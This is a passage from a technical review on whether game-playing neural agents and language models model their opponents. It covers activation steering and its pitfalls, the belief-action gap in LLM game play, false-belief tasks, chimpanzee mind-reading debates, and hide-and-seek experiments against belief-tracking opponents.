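As with erasure, a positive result needs a comparison with random edits of the same size. Researchers should try many random vectors, since their effects varied so much in Sokoban. A vector for another fact the agent uses, such as the location of a wall in the food game, would be a stricter control. If adding this vector sends the agent to the other food item as often as adding the vector for the opponent's goal does, the switch isn't specific to the opponent.

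The response should also depend on the dose. In the poker example, calling is worth $3 - 4p$ chips more than folding, where $p$ is the probability that the opponent has the King. As the inserted belief rises from 0.6 to 0.9, this advantage falls from 0.6 to −0.6, so the agent's preference for calling should weaken and then reverse near $p = 3/4$. Lowering the inserted belief should make the agent call more. Very large doses are uninformative because they damage the network. When Karvonen's edits were too strong, the chess network produced illegal moves and random characters, so Karvonen tested skill only at doses that kept more than 98% of its moves legal.

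*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how to test several doses and how such a test can mislead. A linear probe could perfectly decode from a language model's activations whether something was true. Adding the probe's direction at four increasing doses did not steadily raise or lower how often the model told a rival the truth. But the unedited model never told the rival the truth, so the experiment could detect only an increase. Researchers should therefore start from situations where the agent's action could change in either direction.

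Finally, the new action should be the best response to the inserted belief. A poker agent that folds its Queens after the edit should still call with the King, because the opponent can't hold that card and no other card beats it. If the agent folds Kings too, the edit has probably made it more likely to fold in general. In the food game, inserting "the opponent is going right" should send the agent left only when the left-hand item is then worth more. If the right-hand item were worth three times as much, the agent should go right whatever it believed.

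### Can an edit create the mechanism it seems to find?

Even an edit that produces exactly the right action may do so by a route that the network never uses in ordinary play. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden activations. For an input $x$, they are $h = (x,\ 0,\ x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x .$$

The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. In normal runs, only $h_3$ determines the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on $x = 1$ and patches in activations from a run with $x = 5$, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves $h_3$ unchanged. The activations change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The output changes because the patch uses the difference in $h_1$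 between the two runs to make $h_2$ nonzero.

The same could happen in a game. One activation might correlate with the opponent's goal without affecting the agent's moves. Another might be inactive in every real game but make the agent turn left if it were activated. Patching along a direction that combines the two could make the agent respond to a false goal as the theory predicts, even though it ignores the opponent's goal in ordinary play.

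Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. The model read sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and had to predict "Mary". They searched for a direction that represented the order of the two names by optimising for its effect on the output. Patching along the direction they found in a middle layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the output of later weights, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference. A direction in the residual stream, the running total that passes information between layers, worked much better. Patching along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, or by 127.5% after the same kind of removal, and patching the whole residual stream reduced it by 123.6%. A reduction above 100%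 means that the average preference reversed.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test would also reject good explanations. They apply it to $h_3$, the direction in the three-activation network that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. Keeping only the part of $h_3$ that the output weights can read gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so most of the effect disappears here too. But that part is shorter than length one, and the patching formula requires length one. Rescaling it brings the output back to 5, but the same is true of the supposedly illusory direction. With or without rescaling, $h_3$ doesn't pass the test while the other direction fails. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in so small a network.

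Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the suspect direction made the model choose the other name at most 4.2% of the time. They would treat this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one decision, so a component that shifts the preference halfway can matter even if it doesn't reverse it alone. More broadly, Wu and colleagues regard such effects as real facts about how networks distribute information, not as illusions. That may be right about what a network *can* do, but the question for opponent modelling is how an agent chooses its moves in real games, and a pathway that is inactive in all of them can't affect those choices.

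Editing activations with mean differences carries a similar risk. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct a small network in which adding the mean difference between two classes changes the decision as intended. For one of the two inputs, this works only because it activates a unit that is inactive for every natural input. They also show that an edit can seem harmless in one context but change the output in another. They recommend reporting how far an edit moves activations from their natural range and testing it in several contexts.

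An edit's distance from natural activations is not enough to identify misleading successes. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they could tell which edits relied on them. When a model had to choose between "he" and "she", edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than other successful edits. Directions found by optimisation were especially likely to rely on the planted pathways. For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81–100% of these directions' successes on the he/she task depended mainly on the planted pathway.

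It is less clear how often this happens without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits showed signs of relying on unusual activity in later units. In a test on singular and plural verbs in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, but Liu and Chen had blocked the search from using the main direction known to matter.

Liu and Chen propose a check that researchers could adapt to games. After the edit, they restrict each later unit to the range of values it takes in natural runs with the same output, then measure how much of the decision remains. If an edit made a poker agent fold instead of call, researchers would restrict later units to the range they cover in ordinary hands that the agent folds. If the agent then went back to calling, the edit probably worked through activity that doesn't occur in ordinary folds. The check was good at detecting planted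 pathways that pushed individual units outside their usual range, but it was unreliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

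## Decoding, steering and payoffs compared in language models that play games

Sobotka and colleagues decoded language models' estimates of their opponents, steered those estimates, and calculated what the models could have earned by acting on them. They used the same three models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) for all three analyses, so the results can be compared directly. The probes decoded a good deal of information about the opponents, but steering had weak effects and the models' payoffs were poor.

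The models played three games. In the repeated matrix games, two players each choose A or B in every round. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability. The prompt lists the randomly drawn payoffs and all earlier rounds, but not the opponent's strategy. In the poker games, three language models play a version of Kuhn poker enlarged to 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. In The Chameleon, a word game, one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to avoid detection. In the matrix and poker games, the researchers prompted the models to answer with only their action.

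### Probes against the models' own answers

The researchers trained probes to decode the opponent's strategy, the Nash equilibrium of the matrix game (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone), an opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. They also asked the models directly for each of these and for the secret word. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers on all four of their targets. To decode the secret word, the researchers compared the activations with the model's own vectors for the candidate words instead of training a probe.

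This comparison favours the probes, which are trained on many games labelled with the opponents' true strategies. If an opponent has played A in both of the first two rounds, a model asked for the opponent's strategy might report the observed frequency, 100% A. But the researchers drew the strategies uniformly at random, so the best estimate is 75% A, and a probe can learn this from its training labels. A probe can therefore be more accurate than the model's answer without having found a better estimate inside the model.

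The models' stated beliefs seem poor in poker, though. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, asked Llama 3.1 70B for 1,084 beliefs during two-player poker. Its answers were closer to an estimate based on the cards alone than to one that also used the opponent's actions. The difference was small, 0.014 on a distance measure that is zero for identical distributions.

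The observation baseline is a fairer comparison for the probes. Sobotka and colleagues ran it for Llama in the matrix games. It received every past action and payoff, the payoff table and the round number, plus the candidate strategies or payoff tables when predicting the opponent's type. It predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, but stayed near chance for the opponent's type and for the Nash equilibrium, which the probe decoded well. Llama had therefore turned the raw record into something more useful for predicting the type and the equilibrium. The poker probes had no such baseline, so they may have recovered little more than the betting.

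A description-length test supports the result for the opponent's type. In the early layers, using the activations to encode the labels saved no bits compared with transmitting the labels directly. At the best layer, it reduced the number of bits by a factor of 1.85 for Llama, 1.82 for Qwen3 and 1.20 for gpt-oss.

The opponent's type became harder to decode as the inference required more steps. In the simplest condition, the prompt gave two candidate strategies, such as playing A with probability 0.28 or 0.63, and probes on the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. When each candidate had separate strategies for red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. In the hardest condition, the prompt gave only two payoff tables, the opponent played the equilibrium strategy for one of them, and accuracy was sometimes close to chance. Accuracy also fell with a nonlinear probe, so the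 decline is not mainly because the first probe was linear.

But the opponents may also have been harder to tell apart. In the example prompt for the hardest condition, the two equilibrium strategies play A 51% and 70% of the time. After eight rounds, an ideal observer would identify the opponent's type about 72% of the time, compared with 86% if the strategies played A 28% and 63% of the time. Part of the fall may therefore reflect weaker evidence about the opponent's type, as with Garg's ceilings.

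Sobotka and colleagues also tested how the decoded beliefs changed from round to round. If the two types play A with probabilities 0.28 and 0.63, each A should change the log-odds of the first type by $\ln(0.28/0.63) = -0.81$ in any round. The early changes were about the right size. By round 10, the correlation between decoded and correct changes had fallen below half its initial value, and the decoded changes had become too small.

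### Steering towards a stronger card

To test whether these beliefs affect actions, the researchers steered the models with the probe's weights. In poker, this pushed the model towards believing that an opponent held a higher card. For comparison, they recorded the model's action probabilities in a "contrast" game, in which the opponent really held a higher card and played accordingly. They counted steering as successful if it moved the model's probabilities closer to those in the contrast game, and took 50% as the chance success rate.

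In the matrix games, steering succeeded in about 70% of trials. For gpt-oss in poker, it succeeded about half the time, no better than chance.

This measure ignores the size of the effect. If a model calls 60% of the time without steering and 30% in the contrast game, a steered rate of 59% counts as a success, just as 30% does. The measure can also count general disruption as a success. If a model chooses A with probability 95% without steering and 60% in the contrast game, any edit that makes the model slightly less certain will count. Steering with random vectors of the same size would show how often this happens.

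The contrast game is also an imperfect target in poker. An opponent with a stronger card will often bet differently, which changes the betting history. The model might fold more often in the contrast game because it reacts to large bets, without estimating the card. Steering leaves the visible betting unchanged, so a model that uses its belief about the card might respond sensibly to steering without matching its play in the contrast game. A better target would be the best response to the inserted belief, given the visible betting.

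### What a best response to the decoded belief would earn

For the payoff test, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what the best response to the decoded belief would earn against the opponent's real strategy, and compared it with the expected payoff from the model's own action probabilities. This test doesn't require editing the model.

The best response to the decoded belief earned more in about 95% of games. For Llama, it achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement. Llama's own play closed 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal play.

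The 95% figure makes the models look worse than they are. The best response puts all its probability on one action, so it does better than a model that chooses the same action with probability 99%. The 34.4% figure is more informative. In a game with two actions, a player that chooses the better one with probability $p$ closes a fraction $2p-1$ of the distance from random to optimal play. Llama's result is therefore consistent with choosing the better action about 67% of the time, on an average that gives more weight to games with more at stake.

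Much of this loss has nothing to do with the opponent. In half of all games with independent random payoffs, one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the study's example prompt, B is the better choice whatever the model believes about the opponent, because the model gets 9.6 points for B and 4.2 for A if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 for B and 4.4 for A if the opponent plays B.

Even in the other games, a crude guess about the opponent is often good enough. Consider an agent that ignores the history and always assumes the opponent is equally likely to play A or B. Let $q$ be the probability that the opponent plays A, and let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the advantage of playing A over B against each of the opponent's actions. The average gains over random play are

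$$\text{optimal: } \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lvert q\,d_A + (1-q)\,d_B\rvert \approx 1.35, \qquad \text{equal guess: } \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\left\lvert \tfrac{d_A + d_B}{2}\right\rvert \approx 1.17 ,$$

for payoffs drawn uniformly from 0 to 10 and $q$ from 0 to 1, as in the decoding experiment. So an agent with no opponent model at all would close about 87% of the distance to optimal play. Knowing the opponent's exact strategy is worth only the remaining 13%.

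Llama's 34.4% is far below what this agent would achieve. Llama probably fell short mainly because it failed to choose the higher-payoff action, even when this required no information about its opponent. A sharper test of whether Llama uses its belief would include only games in which the best action under the decoded belief differs from the best action under the equal guess.

### The pull of the letter A

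A bias towards the letter A explains some of the bad choices. When the best response to the decoded belief was A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when it was B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. Llama still favoured A when the researchers listed B first, so it was not just choosing the first option.

This bias could produce a loss as large as the one observed. Suppose a model chooses A 90% of the time when A is better, and B only 44% of the time when B is better. If each is better equally often, the model chooses the better option 67% of the time. It could do this with an accurate belief about its opponent or with no belief at all.

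Writing the decoded belief about the opponent's strategy into the prompt reduced the bias and changed the models' actions considerably, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. This intervention doesn't depend on finding the right direction in the activations. If a model still plays badly with its opponent's strategy in the prompt, at least part of the failure must come after it has the information.

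### Good replies to opponents that the probe can't identify

In a further experiment, this time with the payoff tables in every prompt, Sobotka and colleagues measured how often the models chose the best response to the opponent's true type in the three conditions described above. The share of best responses fell from the simplest condition to the one with red and blue rounds, as did decoding accuracy. But in the hardest condition, where the type was least decodable, the share rose to 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen3, higher than in the simplest condition.

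The researchers suggest that the models may have responded directly to the opponent's past actions and the payoffs, without working out the opponent's type. The prompts for the other conditions also contain more candidate strategies, which may have misled the models.

The equilibrium strategies could also explain the high best-response rate in this condition. The games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Apart from ties, an equilibrium strategy in such a two-action game is either a single action played every time or a mixture that makes the other player's two actions equally good. If the opponent always plays one action, its next move is obvious from its history. If it plays the mixture, either reply is a best response. A high best-response rate here is therefore weak evidence of skilled play, and even weaker evidence that the models identified the type.

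### Three readings of the gap

Sobotka and colleagues use the term "belief-action gap" for the difference between the actions that the models' internal beliefs support and the actions the models take. Their results fit at least three explanations.

| Explanation | Results in favour | Results against |
|---|---|---|
| The model holds a belief but fails to act on it | The probe beats the observation baseline for type and equilibrium; stating the belief in the prompt doesn't consistently raise payoffs | Best responses are most common where the type is least decodable |
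| The probe's direction is only part of what the policy reads | Steering has weak effects | It doesn't explain why a belief stated in the prompt also fails to raise payoffs consistently |
| The probe assembles an estimate that the model never formed | The observation baseline comes close to the probe for the opponent's strategy | The baseline is near chance for type and equilibrium |

The best evidence that the models compute something about their opponents concerns the opponent's type. But the payoff test uses the opponent's strategy, which a linear predictor can estimate almost as well from the game record. The payoff result therefore shows that the prompt contained enough information for much better play, but not that Llama had already computed the estimate and failed to use it.

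In Llama, a probe's accuracy at decoding the type jumped at around layer 30, and the model's next action became easier to predict between layers 35 and 40. The type was still decodable in the final layers, which is evidence against one simple version of the second explanation, in which a different representation replaces the decoded one before the action. But the timing is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that the model used the type to choose its action.

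They reply that the second explanation describes one way the gap could arise. Later layers could use whatever a linear probe can decode, so if the policy uses something else and plays worse as a result, the model has still failed to turn available information into good actions. They add that the payoff comparison doesn't depend on steering, and that the same gap appears in the models' stated beliefs.

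This is a good reply to the question of whether the models make full use of the available information, but it is less helpful for deciding whether they hold beliefs about their opponents in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense. That sense requires the model to use the representation, which the researchers' own use of the term does not.

Newer models' actions fit their stated beliefs better. GPT-5 (August 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) and GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026) couldn't be probed because their activations aren't public, but their stated beliefs could be compared with their actions. In games with two actions, the best response to GPT-5.4 mini's stated belief would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of trials. With three actions, the figure was 28.1%. GPT-5.4 mini had a bias towards B, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, mostly avoided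 such biases. However, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports a "knowing–doing" gap, in which language models' poker actions departed from their stated reasoning.

### Editing beliefs about characters in stories

Researchers have also edited representations of others' beliefs in language models that read stories. Many of these experiments use false-belief tasks. In one, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk while Noor isn't looking. The model has to answer that Noor still believes the jug contains oat milk.

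In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) probed the attention heads of Mistral-7B, which move information between positions in the text. From a group of heads in the middle layers, the probes decoded whether a statement was true from a character's point of view with over 80% accuracy. But steering along these probes' directions did not help. The model answered 33% of false-belief questions correctly without steering, 33% with random vectors and 30% with the vectors for the character's belief.

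Steering worked much better along a different direction, which Zhu and colleagues found by training probes on the character's view and the facts together. Steering towards "true for the character, false in reality" raised accuracy on false-belief questions to 66%. Accuracy when the character had seen the swap fell from 95% to 85%, so the edit partly pushed the model away from describing reality. But the share of stories with both versions answered correctly rose from 31% to 58%. The same edit applied to every story could achieve this if the model already represented whether the character had seen the swap but gave too much weight to the facts. When the question was what the character would do next, accuracy on false-belief stories rose only from 30% to 41%.

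This supports the second explanation of the belief-action gap, because an apparently suitable probe direction had no effect while a related direction had a large one. Prompt wording may also matter. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Bortoletto and colleagues found that representations of other people's beliefs improve with model size but are sensitive to irrelevant changes in the prompt.

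Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used a stricter test by predicting exactly which wrong answer an edit should produce. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a different drink. They proposed that Llama-3-70B first works out the position of the right drink in the story, stores this position as a pointer, and later uses the pointer to fetch the drink's name.

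To test this, they copied activations from another story into the original. The correct answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned, in the original story and "tea", the first drink mentioned, in the other. Copying activations from after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", as expected if the model had already retrieved the name. But copying them from layers 34–52 changed it to "beer", the first drink in the original story, which neither unedited run gave as its answer. The activations copied from these layers must therefore have encoded the answer's position rather than the answer itself.

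The result was consistent across 80 stories that the model could already answer. It is much more specific than moving action probabilities in roughly the right direction. But the model is told who did what and who could see it, so it doesn't have to infer anything from an opponent's behaviour. It also doesn't have to choose a move that earns a good payoff.

A causally important direction may also represent something more general than a belief. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared tasks about false beliefs, outdated photographs, and Python code in which one variable keeps an old copy of a list. In Qwen2.5-14B, mostly the same attention heads affected the answer in all three tasks.

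They then steered 22 of these heads on questions about beliefs. Relative to random vectors, vectors from belief stories moved the model's preference between the two answers by 20.9 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). Vectors from photograph stories moved it by 23.2 logits, and vectors from code by 15.6. Shuffling the vectors among the heads reduced the effects to less than 1 logit. Transfer in other directions was weaker. For example, on questions about code, belief vectors had 36% of the effect of code vectors.

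The heads seem to detect when a record no longer matches the world, whether that record is in a person's mind, a photograph or a variable. The model could still be modelling opponents, since that doesn't require dedicated components. But a researcher who studied only the belief stories might have wrongly described these heads as specialised for representing other minds.

### Expectations, reasoning and choices

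*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) is the closest of these studies to strategic play. Sun and Zhang steered Qwen 2.5-7B with one vector for the model's own altruism and another for the altruism it expects from others. The expectation vector changed the model's predictions of what another player would give it more than the altruism vector did. The model therefore represents its own generosity and that of others at least partly separately, which helps address the concern that editing a belief about another player might only change the agent's own plan.

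Sun and Zhang measured how the expectation vectors changed the model's predictions, but not how they changed its best response to those predictions. Two of their games could test this. In the trust game, the model sends money to another player, the amount triples, and the other player decides how much to return. A model that maximises its money should send more only if it expects to get back over a third of the tripled amount. In the dictator game, the other player makes no decision, so editing the model with the same vector should leave its gift unchanged. If the model gave more in both games, the edit would probably have made it more generous in general.

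Their other results show why researchers need to measure the model's choices as well as its language. In the trust game, steering the model towards forgiveness made its language more forgiving but reduced the amount it sent to a player who had betrayed it.

Whether a model can reason before acting may also affect the gap. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in a grid world with a key, a locked door and no other player. They decoded the model's beliefs about the state of the grid and estimated how much value it lost by not taking the best action under those beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.467 when they forced an immediate answer to 0.268 after the model had reasoned. The decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning, so better state estimates can't explain the improvement.

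The size of the fall is uncertain because Okcu and colleagues had to infer the values of states from the model's own choices. Before reasoning, these inferred values predicted 29.2% of new actions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four actions. After reasoning, they predicted 45.2%, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the value estimates improved. Matrix games avoid this problem because their payoffs are known.

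The researchers also tried to redirect the model's actions by editing activations near the end of its reasoning. Adding a direction associated with the desired action succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random direction. Replacing the activations for up to 12 tokens with those from another decision succeeded in 20.8%. Replacing the written reasoning had a much larger effect, after which the model gave the other decision's action an average probability of about 60–67%. The researchers caution that the failed edits don't show that the model doesn't use the targeted information. When a model reasons at length, much of what determines its action may be in the text it has already written, which it can still use after a few activations are edited.

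## Behaviour that separates modelling an opponent from reacting to it

An agent that models its opponents should sometimes play differently from one that only reacts to them. Comparative psychologists have looked for such behaviour in chimpanzees since the 1970s, and some have concluded that the usual experiments can't detect it.

### Reading minds or reading behaviour

In experiments by Hare, Call and Tomasello, a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one competed for food hidden in one of two cups. The subordinate went for the food more often if the dominant hadn't watched someone hide it. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, reply that a rule about visible behaviour, such as avoiding food that the dominant has faced, would work as well as reasoning about what the dominant knows. When the experimenters replaced the dominant that had watched with one that hadn't, the subordinate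 could still use such a rule and only had to remember which animal had been there.

Philosophers call the general form of this difficulty the logical problem. An animal can't observe what a rival knows, so it has to infer this mental state $m$ from something observable, $s$, and then use $m$ to predict the rival's behaviour $b$. But Halina (2015) points out in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* that an animal that knows $s \to m \to b$ also knows $s \to b$, which makes the same prediction without $m$. The philosopher Robert Lurz calls the shorter rule a "complementary behavior-reading hypothesis", and *Three Responses to the Logical Problem* quotes his claim that every mind-reading hypothesis has one. Povinelli and Vonk argue that better controls can't solve the logical problem, because any control that changes what the rival has seen also changes something the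 subject can observe.

Povinelli and Vonk propose a different kind of test, adapted from a suggestion by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes and now known as the goggles test. A chimpanzee tries on two buckets, a blue one she can see through and a red one she can't. She then meets people wearing these buckets and can beg from one of them. She has never observed how others behave in the buckets, so Povinelli and Vonk would take a preference for begging from the person in the blue one as evidence that she attributes seeing to that person. Andrews (2005), in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, objects that she may have learned only that she can't do things with the red bucket on. Similarly, someone who falls ill after eating a berry can predict that it will make others ill without attributing any mental state to them.

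The results of such tests are mixed. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019), 47 apes first learned that a barrier was either see-through or opaque. They all then watched a video in which an actor saw an object go into a box and stepped behind a barrier that looked the same. While he was there, another character moved the object and then took it away. Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked longer at the box where the actor had last seen the object, and the others showed no preference. But only 30 apes looked at either box at the critical moment, and the two groups did not differ in where they looked first. Kano and colleagues accept that the apes may have learned only whether the barrier blocks a line of sight. In *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues), chimpanzees passed a version in which they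 competed for food, but failed versions that required begging or following someone's gaze. Dogs failed a similar test, judging by the title of *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*. According to the review of *Mindreading Animals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Lurz would instead use illusions to test whether animals predict what others will do from how things look to those others.

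Halina thinks no single experiment can solve the problem, but a varied collection can provide good evidence. Chimpanzees treat a rival as unable to see the food when its eyes are closed, its head is turned away or a screen blocks its view. These situations share no visible cue, so the simplest explanation is that the chimpanzee groups them by what the rival can see. A sceptic can invent a behavioural rule to explain each result, but only after the result is known.

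### What carries over to trained agents

A neural network computes its action probabilities from its history, so there is always a rule that maps observations to actions without reference to the opponent's goals or beliefs. No purely behavioural experiment can exclude this rule, because the network itself implements it.

Opponent modelling doesn't require a concept of mental states. An agent that works out from past hands that its opponent rarely bluffs, and folds for that reason, has inferred a latent variable and acted on it. Povinelli and Vonk would call this behaviour-reading. The goggles test, which asks whether an animal projects its own experience onto others, is therefore mostly irrelevant here. The question for a trained agent is whether it combines its observations of an opponent into an estimate that guides its choices, or follows separate rules that tie particular observations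 to particular moves.

Researchers can also test artificial agents in ways they can't test chimpanzees. They know everything an agent met in training, so they can build opponents for which it can't have memorised a reply. They can reset the agent and give it a different history before the same decision. They can also examine and edit its activations.

We learn little from copying an animal experiment without using these advantages. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018) describes an artificial version of the food competition, in which a subordinate agent learned to behave as if it took into account what the dominant agent could see. Since the subordinate was rewarded with food in this same task, it could instead have learned a rule about the dominant's visible position and orientation.

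### Five behavioural signatures

Each of the following kinds of behaviour excludes one simple explanation and leaves another.

| Behaviour | Explanation it excludes | Explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Different actions in the same visible state after different histories | A reactive policy | Memory of something else, such as the agent's own score |
| Adjustment after an unannounced change of opponent | A fixed habit or convention | Trial and error guided by the agent's own payoffs |
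| Best responses to opponents absent from training | Memorised replies to the training opponents | One strategy that happens to suit the new opponents too |
| Different replies to opponents with equal action frequencies but different rules | Counting the opponent's actions | Learning which reply pays after each action |
| Action fitted to an opponent's false belief | Expecting opponents to act on the facts | A rule such as "opponents go where they last saw the food" |

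Researchers comparing histories should change only what the opponent did. If the agent has also won more often in one history, a difference in its actions may reflect its winnings.

An adjustment after a change of opponent is stronger evidence, but agents can adjust without representing another agent. The Overcooked agent that reassigned its partner after a switch in speeds might have been responding to idleness. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) has a clearer example. One pricing agent couldn't see its rival's price, but could still raise its own by following its own sales and profits. Other agents in the study wrote plans about avoiding price wars or provoking a rival's response. The paper treats these plans as further behaviour, not as direct evidence of how the agents reached their decisions.

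An agent that adjusts slowly when its opponent changes may still be modelling that opponent. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a negotiating agent that models its opponent's average behaviour over all past episodes, and notes that this treats the opponent as unchanging. If the opponent changes after 20 episodes, the old behaviour will outweigh the new in that average for the next 20.

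New opponents test for memorised replies only if different opponents require different actions. If all the opponents fold too often, an agent that always bets will look as though it adapts to each one. Researchers therefore need new opponents that require conflicting replies, such as the poker opponents that never bluff and those that always bluff, against which the lookup table lost chips.

Counting can be ruled out with a game in which a hider chooses left or right each round. A "repeater" hides in the same place as last time with probability 0.8, and a "switcher" changes place with probability 0.8. Both use each side half the time, so a seeker that only counts will win half its rounds against either. A seeker that knows the hider's rule will win 80%. But a seeker could also win 80% by learning from its payoffs that searching the hider's last place usually works, or usually fails, without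 representing what kind of hider it faces.

The classic psychological test of whether someone models another agent uses false beliefs, because an agent that holds one may act differently than the facts would suggest. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), a network called ToMnet learned to predict agents whose target objects sometimes swapped places, which could leave them with false beliefs. ToMnet was tested on 40 agents it hadn't seen in training, and it passed some false-belief tests. But it only predicted the agents' actions and chose none of its own, so it couldn't show whether a player would exploit a rival's mistake.

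Halina's argument about collections of experiments applies here. The table's last column gives a different explanation for each kind of behaviour, so if an agent showed all five, those explanations would require five separate rules, while a single estimate of the opponent might account for them all.

### Playing hide-and-seek against known beliefs

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested language models against opponents whose beliefs they could calculate exactly. In each of 50 rounds, the model and a program simultaneously choose one of two actions. One player, the seeker, gains a point if the actions match and loses one if they differ. The other, the hider, scores the reverse. The simplest opponent with beliefs, ToM0, estimates how often the model chooses each action. ToM1 treats the model as a learner like ToM0, and ToM2 also allows for a model that reasons like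 ToM1. In every round, the researchers know the probability the program assigns to each of the model's actions and the probability that it will choose each of its own.

Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on recorded games, with the best reply to the opponent's actual next action as the label. When it played as seeker against ToM2, one of the opponents in the training data, its average score per match was −13.5 before fine-tuning and +2.3 afterwards. When it played as hider, the average was −14.4 before and −1.2 afterwards.

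The model could have made nearly all of this improvement by becoming harder to predict, without learning anything about ToM2. A player who tosses a coin in every round averages zero against any opponent, because nobody can predict it. The original model's score of −13.5 means it won only 36.5% of rounds, so ToM2 was predicting it well. The fine-tuned model won about 52%, a score of +2.3. With only 20 matches, a coin-tosser's average would typically differ from zero by about 1.6 points, so +2.3 is not clearly better than chance. The fine-tuned model hadn't become unpredictable in general, though, since it scored +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider against GPT-5.4.

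Xie and colleagues then tested whether a fine-tuned model could report what its opponent believed the model would do next. They used a different fine-tuned version, which had learned to write down the opponent's strategy and next action before choosing its own. This version had also improved at playing against ToM2. On six recorded matches of ten rounds each, its mean squared error was 0.0161, higher than the 0.0105 for always answering 50%.

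The reports may still have contained information, even though they were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. The opponents' beliefs were typically only about ten percentage points from 50%, so the constant was hard to beat. If the true belief is 60% and the model's estimate is 80%, its squared error is four times that of the constant, but the estimate is on the correct side of 50%, which is all the model needs to choose the better action. The model's forecasts of the opponent's next action do more to weaken the case for opponent modelling. The researchers took these forecasts from the model's confidence in each answer instead of asking for a number. The forecasts' error was 0.131, against 0.052 for the constant, and within matches they tended to rise when the true probability fell. Better play had not come with better forecasts, at least on this small test.

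### A high score that needs no opponent model

Xie and colleagues also report a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning. As seeker, it scored +38.3 against a win-stay, lose-shift opponent, +1.0 against ToM2 and −8.6 against GPT-5.4. The first score means it won 88% of rounds, which might suggest that it had worked out its opponent's rule.

But a player can beat this opponent without observing its moves. A win-stay, lose-shift hider stays where it is after escaping and moves after being caught. Suppose the seeker has just searched on the left. If the hider escaped, it was on the right and stays there. If the seeker caught it, it was on the left and moves to the right. Either way, it will be on the right next. So a seeker that alternates between left and right wins every round after the first. Alternating also works for a model that hides from a win-stay, lose-shift seeker.

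In one set of 20 matches against this opponent, Qwen2.5-72B scored 48 every time without fine-tuning, the score for losing the first round and winning the other 49, as a player that alternates between actions might. Some models played worse when asked for predictions. When Qwen2.5-32B had to state its opponent's strategy and next action before choosing, its score against the same opponent fell by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider. The size of the fall is uncertain because the prompts and runs differed, but the higher scores evidently did not come from good predictions.

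The reinforcement-learning data did not include GPT-5.4, which adapts in its own way. A player choosing by coin toss would have scored about zero against it, so the trained model's score of −8.6 means that its play was still predictable.

### Why supplying a belief separates inference from use

An agent can fail to adapt because it doesn't work out what its opponent believes, or because it doesn't know how to use that information. Its score alone doesn't show which, but we can test this by telling the agent what the opponent believes. If it then plays well, it can use the information, and its problem was inferring it. If it still plays badly, better inference alone wouldn't have helped.

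Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 54 decisions from six recorded matches. It chose the best action 36 times (66.7%) when it worked from its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 52 times (96.3%) when the researchers replaced that estimate with the true belief.

They also supplied beliefs taken from other matches, a control that is needed because any number in the prompt might lead the model to reason more carefully. True beliefs reduced the average loss from choosing the wrong action by 0.30 points per decision compared with these shuffled beliefs, and by 0.19 compared with the model's own estimates. The model's estimates were therefore better than shuffled beliefs, but with so few matches the difference could be due to chance.

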